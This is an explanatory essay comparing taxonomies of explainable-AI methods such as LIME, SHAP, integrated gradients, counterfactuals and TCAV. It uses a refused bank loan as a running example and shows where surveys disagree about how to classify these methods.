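# Taxonomies of explainable AI: how they conflict, and whether they help anyone choose a method

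## What is an explanation method, and what do taxonomies sort it by?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of machine learning research that tries to make trained models understandable to people. A model is a program that a computer has fitted to past examples, and accurate models are often so large that a complete description would help almost nobody understand them. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of ResNet, a popular image classifier that has about 50 million learned numbers and performs some ten billion arithmetic operations to label one picture.

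An *explanation method* is a procedure that takes a trained model, and usually an input, and returns something meant to help a person understand the model. Researchers publish several hundred papers on explainable AI a year, and reviewers have responded with *taxonomies*, schemes that sort the methods into categories. Each property a taxonomy sorts by is an *axis*. There are now many taxonomies. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) mentions six papers from 2021 alone that offered one. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) merges more than fifty surveys into another.

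### One refused loan

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network, a model built from layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. An applicant earns £30,000, has some credit card debt and made two late payments last year. The network's estimate of her chance of repaying is 0.42. The bank only lends at 0.60 or above, so it refuses her application.

Different people want different explanations of the same system. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues give examples in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019). A refused applicant wants the main reasons for the decision and some idea of what would reverse it. A regulator wants to know how the system behaves as a whole, to check that it complies with the law. A developer may want to know where the model is more or less confident, in order to improve it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) points out that the formality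 and accountability that regulators and auditors look for may conflict with the simplicity that end-users want. A sentence about her income might help the applicant, for example, but not an auditor who needs error rates by postcode. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues included the audience in their definition of explainability in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), so on their account a model can be explainable only to a particular audience.

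### What six methods take in and give back

**LIME**, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It makes thousands of copies of the application with some entries removed, runs each copy through the network and records the scores. Then it fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the real application, and keeps only a handful of entries. The result is a short list showing, for example, how much income and late payments each lowered the score and that a steady job raised it a little. This list is a *feature attribution*, a score for each input feature saying how much it contributed to the output. The weighted sum is a *surrogate model*, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, here only for applications similar to one applicant's.

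Ribeiro and colleagues had developers in mind as much as applicants. They ran LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training data. For one post, LIME's list of influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, a problem that developers could not have detected from the accuracy figure alone.

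**SHAP** also returns a feature attribution. In the version presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), the scores must add up to the difference between this applicant's prediction and the average prediction. If the bank's average is 0.70 and this applicant's prediction is 0.42, the scores must total −0.28, with perhaps −0.15 for income, −0.12 for late payments, −0.05 for card debt and +0.04 for the steady job. SHAP calculates them by revealing the applicant's details one at a time and measuring how the expected prediction changes at each step. It averages these changes over every possible order, because the order can affect the result. In practice it approximates this average, since the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing the difference meets three conditions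 they consider desirable.

**Integrated gradients** uses the network's gradient as well as its scores. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as each entry changes slightly. The method, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), also needs a baseline, a reference input to compare with. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real application and adds up the gradients along the way. The gradient at the application alone is not enough, because the score may have flattened out there, so that another £100 of income changes nothing even though income made a large difference closer to the baseline. The attributions add up to the difference between the network's output for the applicant and its output for the baseline. For pictures, the usual baseline is a black image. A loan form has no obvious equivalent, and the explanation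 of the same refusal could differ depending on whether the baseline is a blank form, an average customer or a customer who only just qualifies.

A **counterfactual explanation** is a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), is an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been offered it with £45,000. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and they stress that this doesn't require explaining the model's internal logic. A refusal usually has many counterfactuals, and they suggest offering several because the person can't always make the smallest change.

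Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observes that people can improve their credit rating by requesting larger credit lines while keeping their spending the same, which doesn't change their ability to repay. A counterfactual explanation that tells applicants a larger credit line would raise their rating is therefore true of the model but bad for the lender.

**TCAV**, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, lets a developer test whether a network is sensitive to a concept that the application form doesn't record, such as seasonal work. The developer gathers applications from seasonal workers and a random set of others, feeds both to the network and records the *activations*, the intermediate numbers, at one layer. The developer then trains a simple linear classifier to tell the two groups apart, and the direction that separates them is the concept activation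 vector. For each application in the refused class, TCAV checks whether a small nudge of the activations in that direction would push the network further towards refusal. The score is the fraction of refused applications for which it would, so 0.8 means eight in ten.

A random set of applications would also yield a direction, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, who presented TCAV in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), repeat the training with different random examples, typically 500 times, and drop the concept unless the fraction differs reliably from one half. Their experiments were on image classifiers, testing for example how much stripes matter to the class "zebra", and some used only 30 pictures to define a concept. Applying the method to seasonal work on a loan form extrapolates from those experiments.

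The last of the six, a **small decision tree**, would replace the network. The bank fits it to past loans to produce a chart of yes-or-no tests, which might refuse an applicant with more than one late payment and an income under £35,000. The applicant can read her own path and the regulator can read the whole chart. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that where the stakes are high, people should build readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate, which Rudin disputes for most problems. Lenders have not always found that objection decisive either. Lipton cites a technical report in which FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gives interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability.

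However, Lipton denies that decision trees are interpretable by nature. He thinks a deep enough tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### Tools that look inside a network

The bank might also use a language model, a neural network trained to continue text, to read applicants' letters and draft replies. LIME or SHAP could mark the words in a letter that most influenced a draft. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a neural network through its internal representations and computations, although researchers disagree about how broadly the word "mechanistic" applies.

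A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations. Staff label a few thousand letters by whether the writer has lost a job, and the probe learns to recover the label from the activations at some layer. If it succeeds on new letters, the information is present at that layer. Whether the language model uses the information when it drafts a reply is a separate matter, and a probe alone can't settle it. (The linear classifier in TCAV is a probe in this sense. The nudge that follows is an attempt to get at use.)

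A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't require anyone to choose the property beforehand. It is a second network, trained to represent the activations with a few features from a large dictionary and to reconstruct the original activations reasonably well from those features. A researcher then reads the letters that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name, such as "medical bills" or "apology", as a hypothesis about what it represents.

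*Activation patching* tests what causes a model's output. Suppose two letters are identical except that one admits a missed payment, and the model drafts a warning in reply to that one and a plain acknowledgement in reply to the other. The researcher runs the model again on the letter without the admission, but replaces the activations at one place in the network with those from the other run. If the model now drafts a warning, that place carries information that makes the difference between the two drafts.

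*Circuit analysis* combines the results of many such tests into a diagram of the parts that together produce a behaviour. In the bank's case, one component might pick out the phrase about the missed payment, another might carry that information to the point where the reply begins, and a third might make the words of a warning more likely there. One way to check the diagram is to disable everything outside it and see whether the model still writes the warning.

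### The axes

Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain, propose or refer to taxonomies and found only three distinctions that recurred across the group.

The first is whether a method is *ante-hoc*, meaning it builds a model that is understandable by design, or *post-hoc*, meaning it explains a model that is already trained. The tree that the bank deploys is ante-hoc. LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients, counterfactuals and TCAV are all post-hoc. But a tree is a post-hoc surrogate if the bank keeps its network and fits the tree to the network's decisions rather than to past loans.

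Taxonomies also sort methods as *model-agnostic or model-specific*. A model-agnostic method needs only inputs and outputs, so it works on any model, while a model-specific one relies on the internals of one kind of model. This distinction alone can rule out methods. A bank that rents its scoring model from a vendor and sees only the scores can run LIME but not integrated gradients or TCAV. SHAP belongs to both categories because Lundberg and Lee describe several ways of computing it. Kernel SHAP uses only the model's inputs and outputs, while Deep SHAP uses the structure of neural networks to reduce computation.

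The remaining shared axis is whether an explanation is *local*, covering a single prediction, or *global*, covering the model's behaviour as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues warn against inferring one from the other, because income might dominate the network's decisions across all applicants but hardly matter for this one, or the reverse. To connect the two, their add-on SP-LIME picks a small, varied set of predictions and shows the explanation for each. Kim and colleagues describe TCAV as global, but its fraction covers only one class of inputs, the refused applicants. Some authors have proposed "cohort" as a category for explanations between local and global.

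*Output format*, the form an explanation takes, is one of two further properties that matter to anyone who has to use an explanation. A table of decimals that suits the developer may mean nothing to the applicant. Speith adopts the formats listed in an earlier survey by Vilone and Longo (numbers, rules, text, pictures and mixtures) and adds arguments and whole models.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Surveys use related terms. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) uses "fidelity". To measure it, you run the network and its readable imitation on the same loan applications and compare their decisions. If they agree on 92 out of 100, fidelity is 92%, even if both are wrong about who repays. Gilpin and colleagues prefer "completeness", which is greater when an explanation lets a person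 anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. They expect more complete explanations to be harder to understand.

Unlike the other properties, faithfulness has to be measured case by case. The bank knows that LIME is local and model-agnostic before running it, but how closely LIME's weighted sum follows the network around this applicant depends on both the network and the applicant. The match may be close for her and poor for the next person. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful weighted sum to find.

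Here are LIME and the small tree on all five.

| | LIME, applied to the bank's network | Small decision tree, used instead of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Ante-hoc or post-hoc | Post-hoc | Ante-hoc |
| Model-agnostic or model-specific | Model-agnostic | Model-specific for Schwalbe and Finzel; Speith applies this axis only to post-hoc methods |
| Local or global | Local | Global, and each path is also a local explanation |
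| Output format | A few weighted features, often drawn as bars | Rules, or the tree itself |
| Faithfulness | Varies from applicant to applicant | Exact, because the tree makes the decision |

### Where the axes came from

Lipton's 2016 essay did much to shape the current split between ante-hoc and post-hoc methods. Lipton objected that papers kept calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and separated *transparency* (how does the model work?) from *post-hoc explanation* (what else can we learn from it?). A model could be transparent because a person can step through the entire calculation, because each part has an intuitive meaning, or because the training procedure is well understood. Post-hoc explanations could be texts, visualisations, local explanations or similar examples. So in 2016 "local" was one kind of post-hoc explanation and not yet a separate axis.

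Two years later Guidotti and colleagues gave it that standing. They sorted the literature by the problem each paper tried to solve, and most of these problems apply to the loan example. Imitating the whole network with a readable model would serve the regulator, and explaining a single outcome would serve the applicant. Inspecting the network, for instance by plotting its score against income, is more of a developer's job. Designing a transparent model from the start is Rudin's option. They also noticed that most of the papers they reviewed didn't state explicitly whether a method was local or global, few considered the user's expertise, and none had run real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

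Gilpin and colleagues, also in 2018, instead sorted methods by whether they explain how a network *processes* an input, explain what it *represents* inside, or belong to a system built to produce its own explanations. LIME falls under processing and concept activation vectors under representation. The distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific methods goes back to earlier work on extracting rules from neural networks. Researchers called these methods "pedagogical" if they looked only at inputs and outputs, and "decompositional" if they worked neuron by neuron.

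### Three uses of a taxonomy

Surveys often give several purposes for their taxonomies in the same paragraph. One purpose is teaching. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say their ultimate goal is a thorough taxonomy that newcomers can use as reference material. Another is organising research. Schwalbe and Finzel hope that researchers will spot combinations of properties that nobody has tried, and Arya and colleagues put a question mark wherever their software toolkit has no method for a category.

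The third use is choosing a method, and survey authors make their strongest claims about this one. Arya and colleagues call their taxonomy "actionable" because it helps users choose an approach for a given application. Schwalbe and Finzel aim to support practitioners looking for a suitable method, among other readers. Others have used taxonomies this way. For example, *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) adopts Speith's taxonomy to guide the selection of methods for a decision-support system. Speith also passes on some sensible but tentative suggestions about which categories suit whom. Local explanations may suit people affected by a decision more than regulators, and model-specific methods may suit developers who want to explore a model's internals.

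A taxonomy can be useful for teaching or for organizing a literature without predicting anything about the methods in it. To help someone choose a method, its categories must also narrow the field to methods that would serve the person who needs the explanation about equally well. Suppose the bank does rent its model and needs a local, post-hoc, model-agnostic method to give the refused applicant an explanation. LIME, Kernel SHAP and counterfactual explanations all qualify. The applicant would get a list of weights from LIME, a list from SHAP that might rank her income differently, or an income target of £45,000 from a counterfactual. The three axes give the bank no reason to prefer any one of these, because all three methods fall in the same category on each axis.

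## How do the taxonomies differ, and do they agree on where a method belongs?

To narrow the field further, the bank could look for a taxonomy that divides methods more finely, and it would have many to choose from. Schwalbe and Finzel reviewed over 70 surveys of explainable AI, most of them from 2019 to 2021, and describe about fifty in detail. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Vilone and Longo, 2020) sorts the whole literature into four main clusters, one of which is review articles. Schwalbe and Finzel count 53 articles in that cluster.

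The closest recent figure is for surveys rather than taxonomies. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) describes a search that found 30 comprehensive surveys published since 2022. The search skipped the main preprint server and dropped anything more than a year old with fewer than ten citations. Together, the 30 surveys cover over 100 methods, but about 82% of those methods appear in fewer than five surveys. So two surveys will often cover different methods, even if they classify methods the same way.

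The literature to sort is also very large. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) started from over 18,000 papers on explainable AI. *Position* (2026), which argues for more work on the field's foundations, found 617 such papers at three machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024.

### Four ways to build a taxonomy

Speith sorts the eleven papers in the review into four approaches, according to the basis each paper uses for its categories. Two of the approaches have only one paper each.

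A *functioning-based* taxonomy sorts methods by how they get information out of a model. Speith's example, a 2019 survey by Samek and Müller, has categories for methods that change the input slightly and record what happens to the output, methods that use the model's structure (in neural networks, often the gradients), and meta-explanations, which combine explanations from other methods. Speith adds two categories from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, for modifying a model's architecture and for extracting examples, and recommends functioning-based taxonomies to people who want to develop new methods.

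McDermid and colleagues (2021) mostly sort by *result*, meaning what the user gets back. Speith lists three kinds of result: scores for features, surrogate models and examples. Speith thinks this approach suits people choosing a method for an application, because they usually know what kind of explanation their users need. McDermid and colleagues file counterfactuals under examples and both LIME and SHAP under feature importance. The bank can therefore rule out LIME and SHAP if it wants to give its applicant a target to aim for, but it still has to choose between them if it wants a list of scores.

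Five of the eleven papers take a *conceptual* approach. They describe each method on several largely independent dimensions, usually the three shared axes and some others, so a method doesn't have to fit into a single category. Authors can add dimensions as they need them, and Sokol and Flach propose more than 30. Speith recommends this approach for an overview of the field and as a starting point for work across disciplines. But 30 dimensions are too many for an overview, as Speith points out, and the core ones are technical. A psychologist may care more about how an explanation helps people understand than about whether the method is model-agnostic.

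In *Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (2021), Vilone and Longo built a conceptual taxonomy around output format, a dimension they thought others had neglected. They began with around 170 peer-reviewed papers and followed the reference lists until they found no new papers. They sorted the methods into five output formats, which Speith later adopted, and divided each format by the type of model that a method can explain. Text is the only format without a group of model-agnostic methods.

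The remaining four papers, including the one by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, use a *mixed* approach. They divide methods into ante-hoc and post-hoc, divide the post-hoc ones into model-agnostic and model-specific, and then list kinds of explanation at the lowest level. Roughly the same four kinds appear in all four papers: simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add text explanations and explanations by example. Their paper covers about 400 contributions, using this scheme and a second one for deep learning.

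Speith recommends mixed taxonomies to newcomers because they combine the main distinctions and tend to cover many methods, but also warns readers to treat them with caution. Drawing the kinds side by side suggests that they are equally important and that a method can belong to only one. Speith calls both suggestions highly misleading, and newcomers are the readers least likely to notice the problem. Speith didn't test any of these recommendations on readers, so they are one well-informed person's judgement.

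### Six methods in four surveys

Speith also looked up seven popular methods in the surveys that classify them. The table below shows six of the methods and four of the surveys, including mixed taxonomies by Angelov and colleagues (2021) and by Belle and Papantonis (2021). One of the methods, DeepLIFT, scores input features by comparing a network's activations on an input with its activations on a reference input and passing the differences back layer by layer.

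| | Angelov and colleagues | Belle and Papantonis | McDermid and colleagues | Samek and Müller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Surrogate model | Simplification | Feature importance (perturbation) | Surrogates |
| SHAP | Feature-oriented | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | – |
| Counterfactual explanations | – | Local explanation | Example-based | – |
| TCAV | Concept model | – | – | Meta-explanation |
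| Integrated gradients | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (gradient) | Local perturbations |
| DeepLIFT | – | Feature relevance | Feature importance (perturbation) | Leveraging structure |

All three surveys that cover SHAP group it with the methods that score features, and they differ only in wording.

Taxonomies classify LIME as a surrogate model, a simplification or a feature importance method, but the first two are names for the same category. LIME belongs in both of the remaining categories, because it fits a surrogate and reports the surrogate's weights as importance scores. According to Speith's comparison of the categories, McDermid and colleagues have no category for surrogates, so they couldn't have classified LIME as one.

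The taxonomies classify counterfactual explanations and TCAV differently. Belle and Papantonis are inconsistent about counterfactuals, which they list as local explanations in their overview but describe in the section on simplification. TCAV tests for concepts, so the label "concept model" is reasonable. Samek and Müller's label, "meta-explanation", is harder to understand, because TCAV works on the network's own activations and not on the output of another explanation method. They may have been thinking of how TCAV computes a sensitivity for each input and combines the sensitivities into one fraction.

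The last two entries, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, are the oddest. McDermid and colleagues describe integrated gradients as gradient-based and DeepLIFT as perturbation-based. Samek and Müller put integrated gradients under perturbations and DeepLIFT among the methods that exploit a model's structure. The two surveys seem to disagree about integrated gradients because each classified a different part of the procedure. The method moves from the baseline to the real application, which is a kind of perturbation, and takes gradients along the way.

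Bank staff who see only the scores from a vendor's model might wrongly conclude from Samek and Müller's label that they could run integrated gradients in addition to LIME.

### An audit of ten taxonomies

Speith picked papers that seemed representative and didn't search systematically. A second audit, of mostly different papers, reached a similar result. Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, checked each of ten taxonomies for three faults. A taxonomy is redundant if one of its dimensions follows from another, incomplete if some methods fit none of its categories, and inconsistent if its categories clash or cut across each other. All ten had at least one of these.

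Søgaard often exposes a fault in a taxonomy by asking for an example that should exist if the taxonomy were sound. Carvalho and colleagues (2019), for instance, have one dimension for intrinsic (ante-hoc) and post-hoc methods and another for pre-model, in-model and post-model methods. Søgaard asks what an intrinsic method with post-model explanations would be. There can't be one, because "in-model" just means intrinsic and "post-model" just means post-hoc. The only new category is "pre-model", which covers ways of analysing data before there is a model. These methods don't explain a model, so it is hard to say whether they are local or global.

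Adadi and Berrada distinguish model-specific from model-agnostic methods, and Søgaard asks where they would put a method that works on every known model but not on every possible one. Such a method could change category as new kinds of model appear, even if the method itself stayed the same.

A redundant dimension wastes space but needn't mislead anyone about a method. It matters more to researchers who scan a taxonomy for combinations that nobody has tried, as Schwalbe and Finzel hope they will. An empty cell may be an unexplored idea or a contradiction in terms, and researchers can't tell which from the taxonomy alone, though Søgaard's questions help.

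Søgaard then compared how the surveys classify individual methods on the two most common axes, local versus global and intrinsic versus post-hoc. Only six methods appeared in more than one survey, and the surveys classified four of them differently.

Most surveys classify LIME as local, but Das and colleagues (2020) classify it as both local and global, perhaps because of its add-on, SP-LIME. Søgaard replies that anyone can compute summary statistics from local explanations, so by that reasoning every local method would also be global.

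Six methods is a small sample, and LIME's case shows that one survey placing a method differently is enough to count as a disagreement. But several surveys include these methods, and the axes are the ones surveys most often share, so the placements should have been most likely to match here.

### Why the placements differ

Much of the confusion in mixed taxonomies comes from listing categories from several axes at the same level. In Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' list, "local" refers to how much of the model an explanation covers, "visual" to what it looks like, and "simplification" to building a simpler model. One explanation can therefore fit several categories. If integrated gradients scores the pixels of one picture and a developer displays the scores as a heat map, the explanation is local, visual and a set of feature relevance scores. Speith thinks LIME could plausibly go in all four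 categories that mixed taxonomies share.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues place LIME under both simplification and local explanation. But they discuss SHAP under feature relevance, even though they describe it as giving a score "for each particular prediction", which makes it as local as LIME. They also define simplification as building a whole new system from the trained model. That definition describes a small tree fitted to all of the bank's decisions much better than it describes LIME, which imitates the network only around one applicant.

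Branching diagrams make the overlap hard to see because they give each method one path from top to bottom, and few authors add that a method might belong on several branches. Speith names Minh and colleagues as a notable exception among the mixed papers.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) mix axes in a different way. They sort explanations into examples, attribution, hidden semantics and rules. Søgaard objects that hidden semantics (what the units inside a network represent) is a part of the model to explain, whereas examples and rules are forms of explanation. A study of what a network's units represent could report its findings as attributions, and would then fit two of the four types.

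The vocabulary can also be confusing. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat "explanation by simplification" and architecture modification as separate categories, but a reader might expect the first to mean simplifying the model itself, which is closer to the second. Speith prefers "ante-hoc" to "transparent" because a person can have access to every weight in a neural network, which makes it transparent in one sense, and still not understand it. Authors also define "local" and "global" in slightly different ways, or don't define them.

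Søgaard argues that "post-hoc" means different things for local and global methods. A local method such as LIME is post-hoc because it runs after the network has made a prediction, while a global method such as a probe is post-hoc because it is trained after the network. Søgaard concludes that any taxonomy using both the local-global and post-hoc distinctions is, strictly speaking, inconsistent. That seems too severe, because LIME also needs a trained network. Readers who take "post-hoc" to mean "after training" in both cases will rarely go wrong.

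Some methods are hard to classify as intrinsic or post-hoc, though. Søgaard asks which category a probe belongs to if a developer trains it alongside the network during the last round of the network's training, and there is no obvious answer. TracIn is a real example. It estimates how much individual training examples influenced a model by using copies of the model from several points during training, so it doesn't run entirely before training ends or only on the finished model.

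### Do different purposes excuse the differences?

Speith partly defends this variety, arguing that the range of methods is too broad for one useful taxonomy, so every author has to concentrate on some aspects and leave out others. Speith links this to explanatory pluralism, the view in the philosophy of science that there can be several legitimate explanations of the same thing. But Speith acknowledges that such discrepancies defeat the purpose of a taxonomy in the strict sense, as a formal account of what exists in a field.

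Taxonomies that sort different things can coexist without conflict. *Developing and Refining a Multidimensional Taxonomy of Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2026) distinguishes taxonomies that classify methods, taxonomies that classify the explanations systems provide, and a smaller group that classifies what users want to know. One taxonomy in the smaller group is based on an online survey in which 84 people expressed 315 needs for explanation in everyday software. Its main categories include privacy and security, and the user interface. Since it doesn't classify methods such as LIME, it can't contradict a survey of methods that puts LIME under surrogates.

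A simple way to test whether two taxonomies disagree about where a method belongs is to check whether both placements could be true. A counterfactual explanation is local because it concerns one applicant, and it is also an example because it describes a similar application that would have succeeded. LIME both fits a surrogate and returns feature scores. These surveys describe different properties of one method, as the pluralist says they may.

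Different purposes can't explain why the two surveys reached opposite results on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, because both were sorting by how a method works. They also don't explain why Angelov and colleagues and Belle and Papantonis leave local and visual explanations out of the model-specific branch. Speith finds no basis for this omission. Integrated gradients is model-specific, explains one prediction at a time and often produces heat maps, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues give other examples of such methods. Carvalho and colleagues make the same distinction twice, which no purpose seems to require.

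Of the seven methods in Speith's full table, only those two have placements that clearly conflict, with TCAV as a doubtful third. The other disagreements arise because the taxonomies use different axes and different words, so the table contains fewer contradictions than it first appears to.

"Surrogate model" and "feature importance" can both be correct descriptions of LIME, but people choosing a method can see this only if they already know how LIME works, and many readers turn to a survey to learn that. Speith argues that taxonomies with different aims might well differ in their details, but that the existing ones differ in their most important categories. Speith adds that even a justified difference makes it hard for someone without a background in the field to get an overview.

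The defence also assumes that the taxonomies have different purposes, but their stated purposes are often the same. Schwalbe and Finzel want theirs to serve beginners, practitioners and researchers. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues write for newcomers, for researchers who want to look up a specific technique, and for professionals in other disciplines. Speith assigned each approach to a particular kind of reader after the taxonomies had appeared.

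### One more taxonomy

Several authors have tried to resolve these differences with a single scheme. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues already wanted "a complete unified framework" in 2019. In a more thorough attempt, Schwalbe and Finzel collected terms from the surveys, identified synonyms, and arranged the remaining terms in the order in which someone might build an explanation system, from defining the problem, to deciding what properties the explanation method should have, to choosing measures to evaluate it. They call the result complete with respect to the existing literature. Merging made sense because even the most detailed earlier collections each contained aspects that the others lacked.

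Speith's review also ends with a new taxonomy, and proposes a database of methods and a decision tree for choosing one. The taxonomy adds two dimensions, functioning and result, to the conceptual approach. This fixes the main problem with mixed taxonomies, because "local" and "visual" no longer share a level, and LIME can count as both a surrogate and a source of feature scores.

But Speith then uses it to classify the two methods on which the surveys had disagreed most, counterfactual explanations and TCAV, and puts the results of both under feature relevance. No survey in the table had put either method there, so counterfactual explanations, which the surveys had split between two categories, now have a third. Speith adds that the two methods measure very different kinds of feature, since counterfactuals deal with the model's own inputs and TCAV with user-defined concepts, and suggests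 subcategories to separate them.

Søgaard, too, concluded the audit by proposing a taxonomy, with two axes.

Later papers added more taxonomies and frameworks. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) summarises the differing schemes of earlier surveys, including Schwalbe and Finzel's, then introduces its own, partly to reduce ambiguity. Its six components range from the data to the channel that communicates the explanation. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which covers systems that learn by trial and error, notes that earlier surveys of the subject use different taxonomies. It adds another, which sorts over 250 papers by what they explain and how they produce the explanation. *GFGE* (2026) accepts that the usual axes are useful for comparing techniques, but offers a unifying framework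 because existing categories don't require a single record of where the evidence for an explanation came from, how it was transformed and how it passed from analyst to recipient.

The schemes meant to unify the taxonomies have added to their number. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* adopted Speith's unifying scheme, but later authors who wanted order mostly built their own.

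The evidence on why researchers keep proposing new taxonomies is indirect, and comes mostly from how they justify their work. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, presents a mathematical taxonomy of methods that score features for a single prediction. It justifies the taxonomy in a typical way, with a table comparing it to earlier surveys on eight dimensions. The comparison looks fair because it decides ambiguous cases in favour of the earlier survey, but an author who picks the dimensions can nearly always find something that earlier work left out. Sokol and Flach's list of 30 properties, for instance, gives an author 27,405 ways to choose four axes.

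Surveys have also become more specialised, and researchers in each specialism can argue for their own categories. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) lists earlier surveys on semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel of an image), visual analytics and foundation models in computer vision, as well as general ones. Speith blames the lack of uniformity mainly on the field's youth and rapid growth rather than on the taxonomies themselves.

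Schwalbe and Finzel suggest a more mundane reason. In much of the work they reviewed, the taxonomy is just the chapter structure of a survey. A survey of hundreds of papers needs headings, and a new survey with a different selection of papers will need different ones. This would also help explain why so many authors present their categories as if they were exclusive, since a method may have several relevant properties, but its main description usually goes in only one chapter.

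## Does a method's category predict what it will say?

A category can help someone choose a method only if the methods in it behave alike, and differently from those outside it, in a way that the applicant, the developer or the regulator cares about. Consistent classification isn't enough, because surveys could all sort methods by year of publication without helping anyone choose.

The question is easiest to test on feature attribution methods, because they have exact formulas. Surveys often divide them into *gradient-based* methods, which use the model's derivatives, and *perturbation-based* methods, which change the input. The four methods below are all local and post-hoc. Only the gradient-based ones need access to the network's internals, so for these four the division matches the one between model-specific and model-agnostic methods.

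### Four formulas

Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for the input, $x_i$ for one of its features and $x'$ for the baseline.

*Gradient times input* multiplies each feature by the model's slope at the input:

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

*Occlusion* sets one feature to its baseline value, leaves the others alone and records how far the output falls:

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_i \text{ replaced by } x'_i)$$

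The *Shapley value*, which SHAP approximates, averages the effect of adding a feature over every combination of the others:

$$\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the output when the features in $S$ have their real values and the rest have their baseline values. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

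*Integrated gradients* averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) proves that for a linear model and a baseline of zero, gradient times input, occlusion and integrated gradients all produce exact Shapley values. Differences between these methods therefore come from how they treat curves, kinks and interactions between features.

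### Two small functions

Suppose the bank sets the size of a loan from an applicant's income, $x_1$, and deposit, $x_2$, scaled so that this applicant has 1 of each and the baseline has 0. Under a threshold rule, it lends $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which is 0 until the sum of income and deposit passes 1. Under a bottleneck rule, it lends $\min(x_1, 2x_2)$, the smaller of her income and twice her deposit. Both rules give her a loan of 1.

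| Method | Type | Threshold rule | Bottleneck rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Gradient | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Occlusion | Perturbation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Shapley value | Perturbation | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Under the threshold rule, the slope at her application is 1 in both directions, so gradient times input gives (1, 1). Removing either feature cuts the loan from 1 to 0, so occlusion also gives (1, 1). The Shapley value averages over both orders of adding the features. The first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1, so each gets 0.5. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the diagonal, which is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so it also gives 0.5 each. Each method therefore agrees with one from the other category and disagrees with the other method in its own category.

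A different property, *completeness*, does separate these results. It requires a method's scores to add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, which is 1 here. The Shapley value and integrated gradients both satisfy completeness and give interchangeable features equal scores. Income and deposit are interchangeable in the loan rule, so each must get 0.5. Occlusion and gradient times input violate completeness here, since each method's scores total 2.

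All four methods rank income and deposit equally here, so the difference matters only to users who read the scores as amounts.

Under the bottleneck rule, the gradient/perturbation axis predicts the methods' answers well. Income is the limit everywhere along the diagonal, so both gradient methods give it all the credit, (1, 0). The perturbation methods also try applications with no deposit, where the loan is zero, so they rank the two features equally. The (1, 0) answer is more useful to an applicant who wants a bigger loan, because a bigger deposit wouldn't get her one. The equal ranking is more useful if she wants to know what she needed to get any loan at all.

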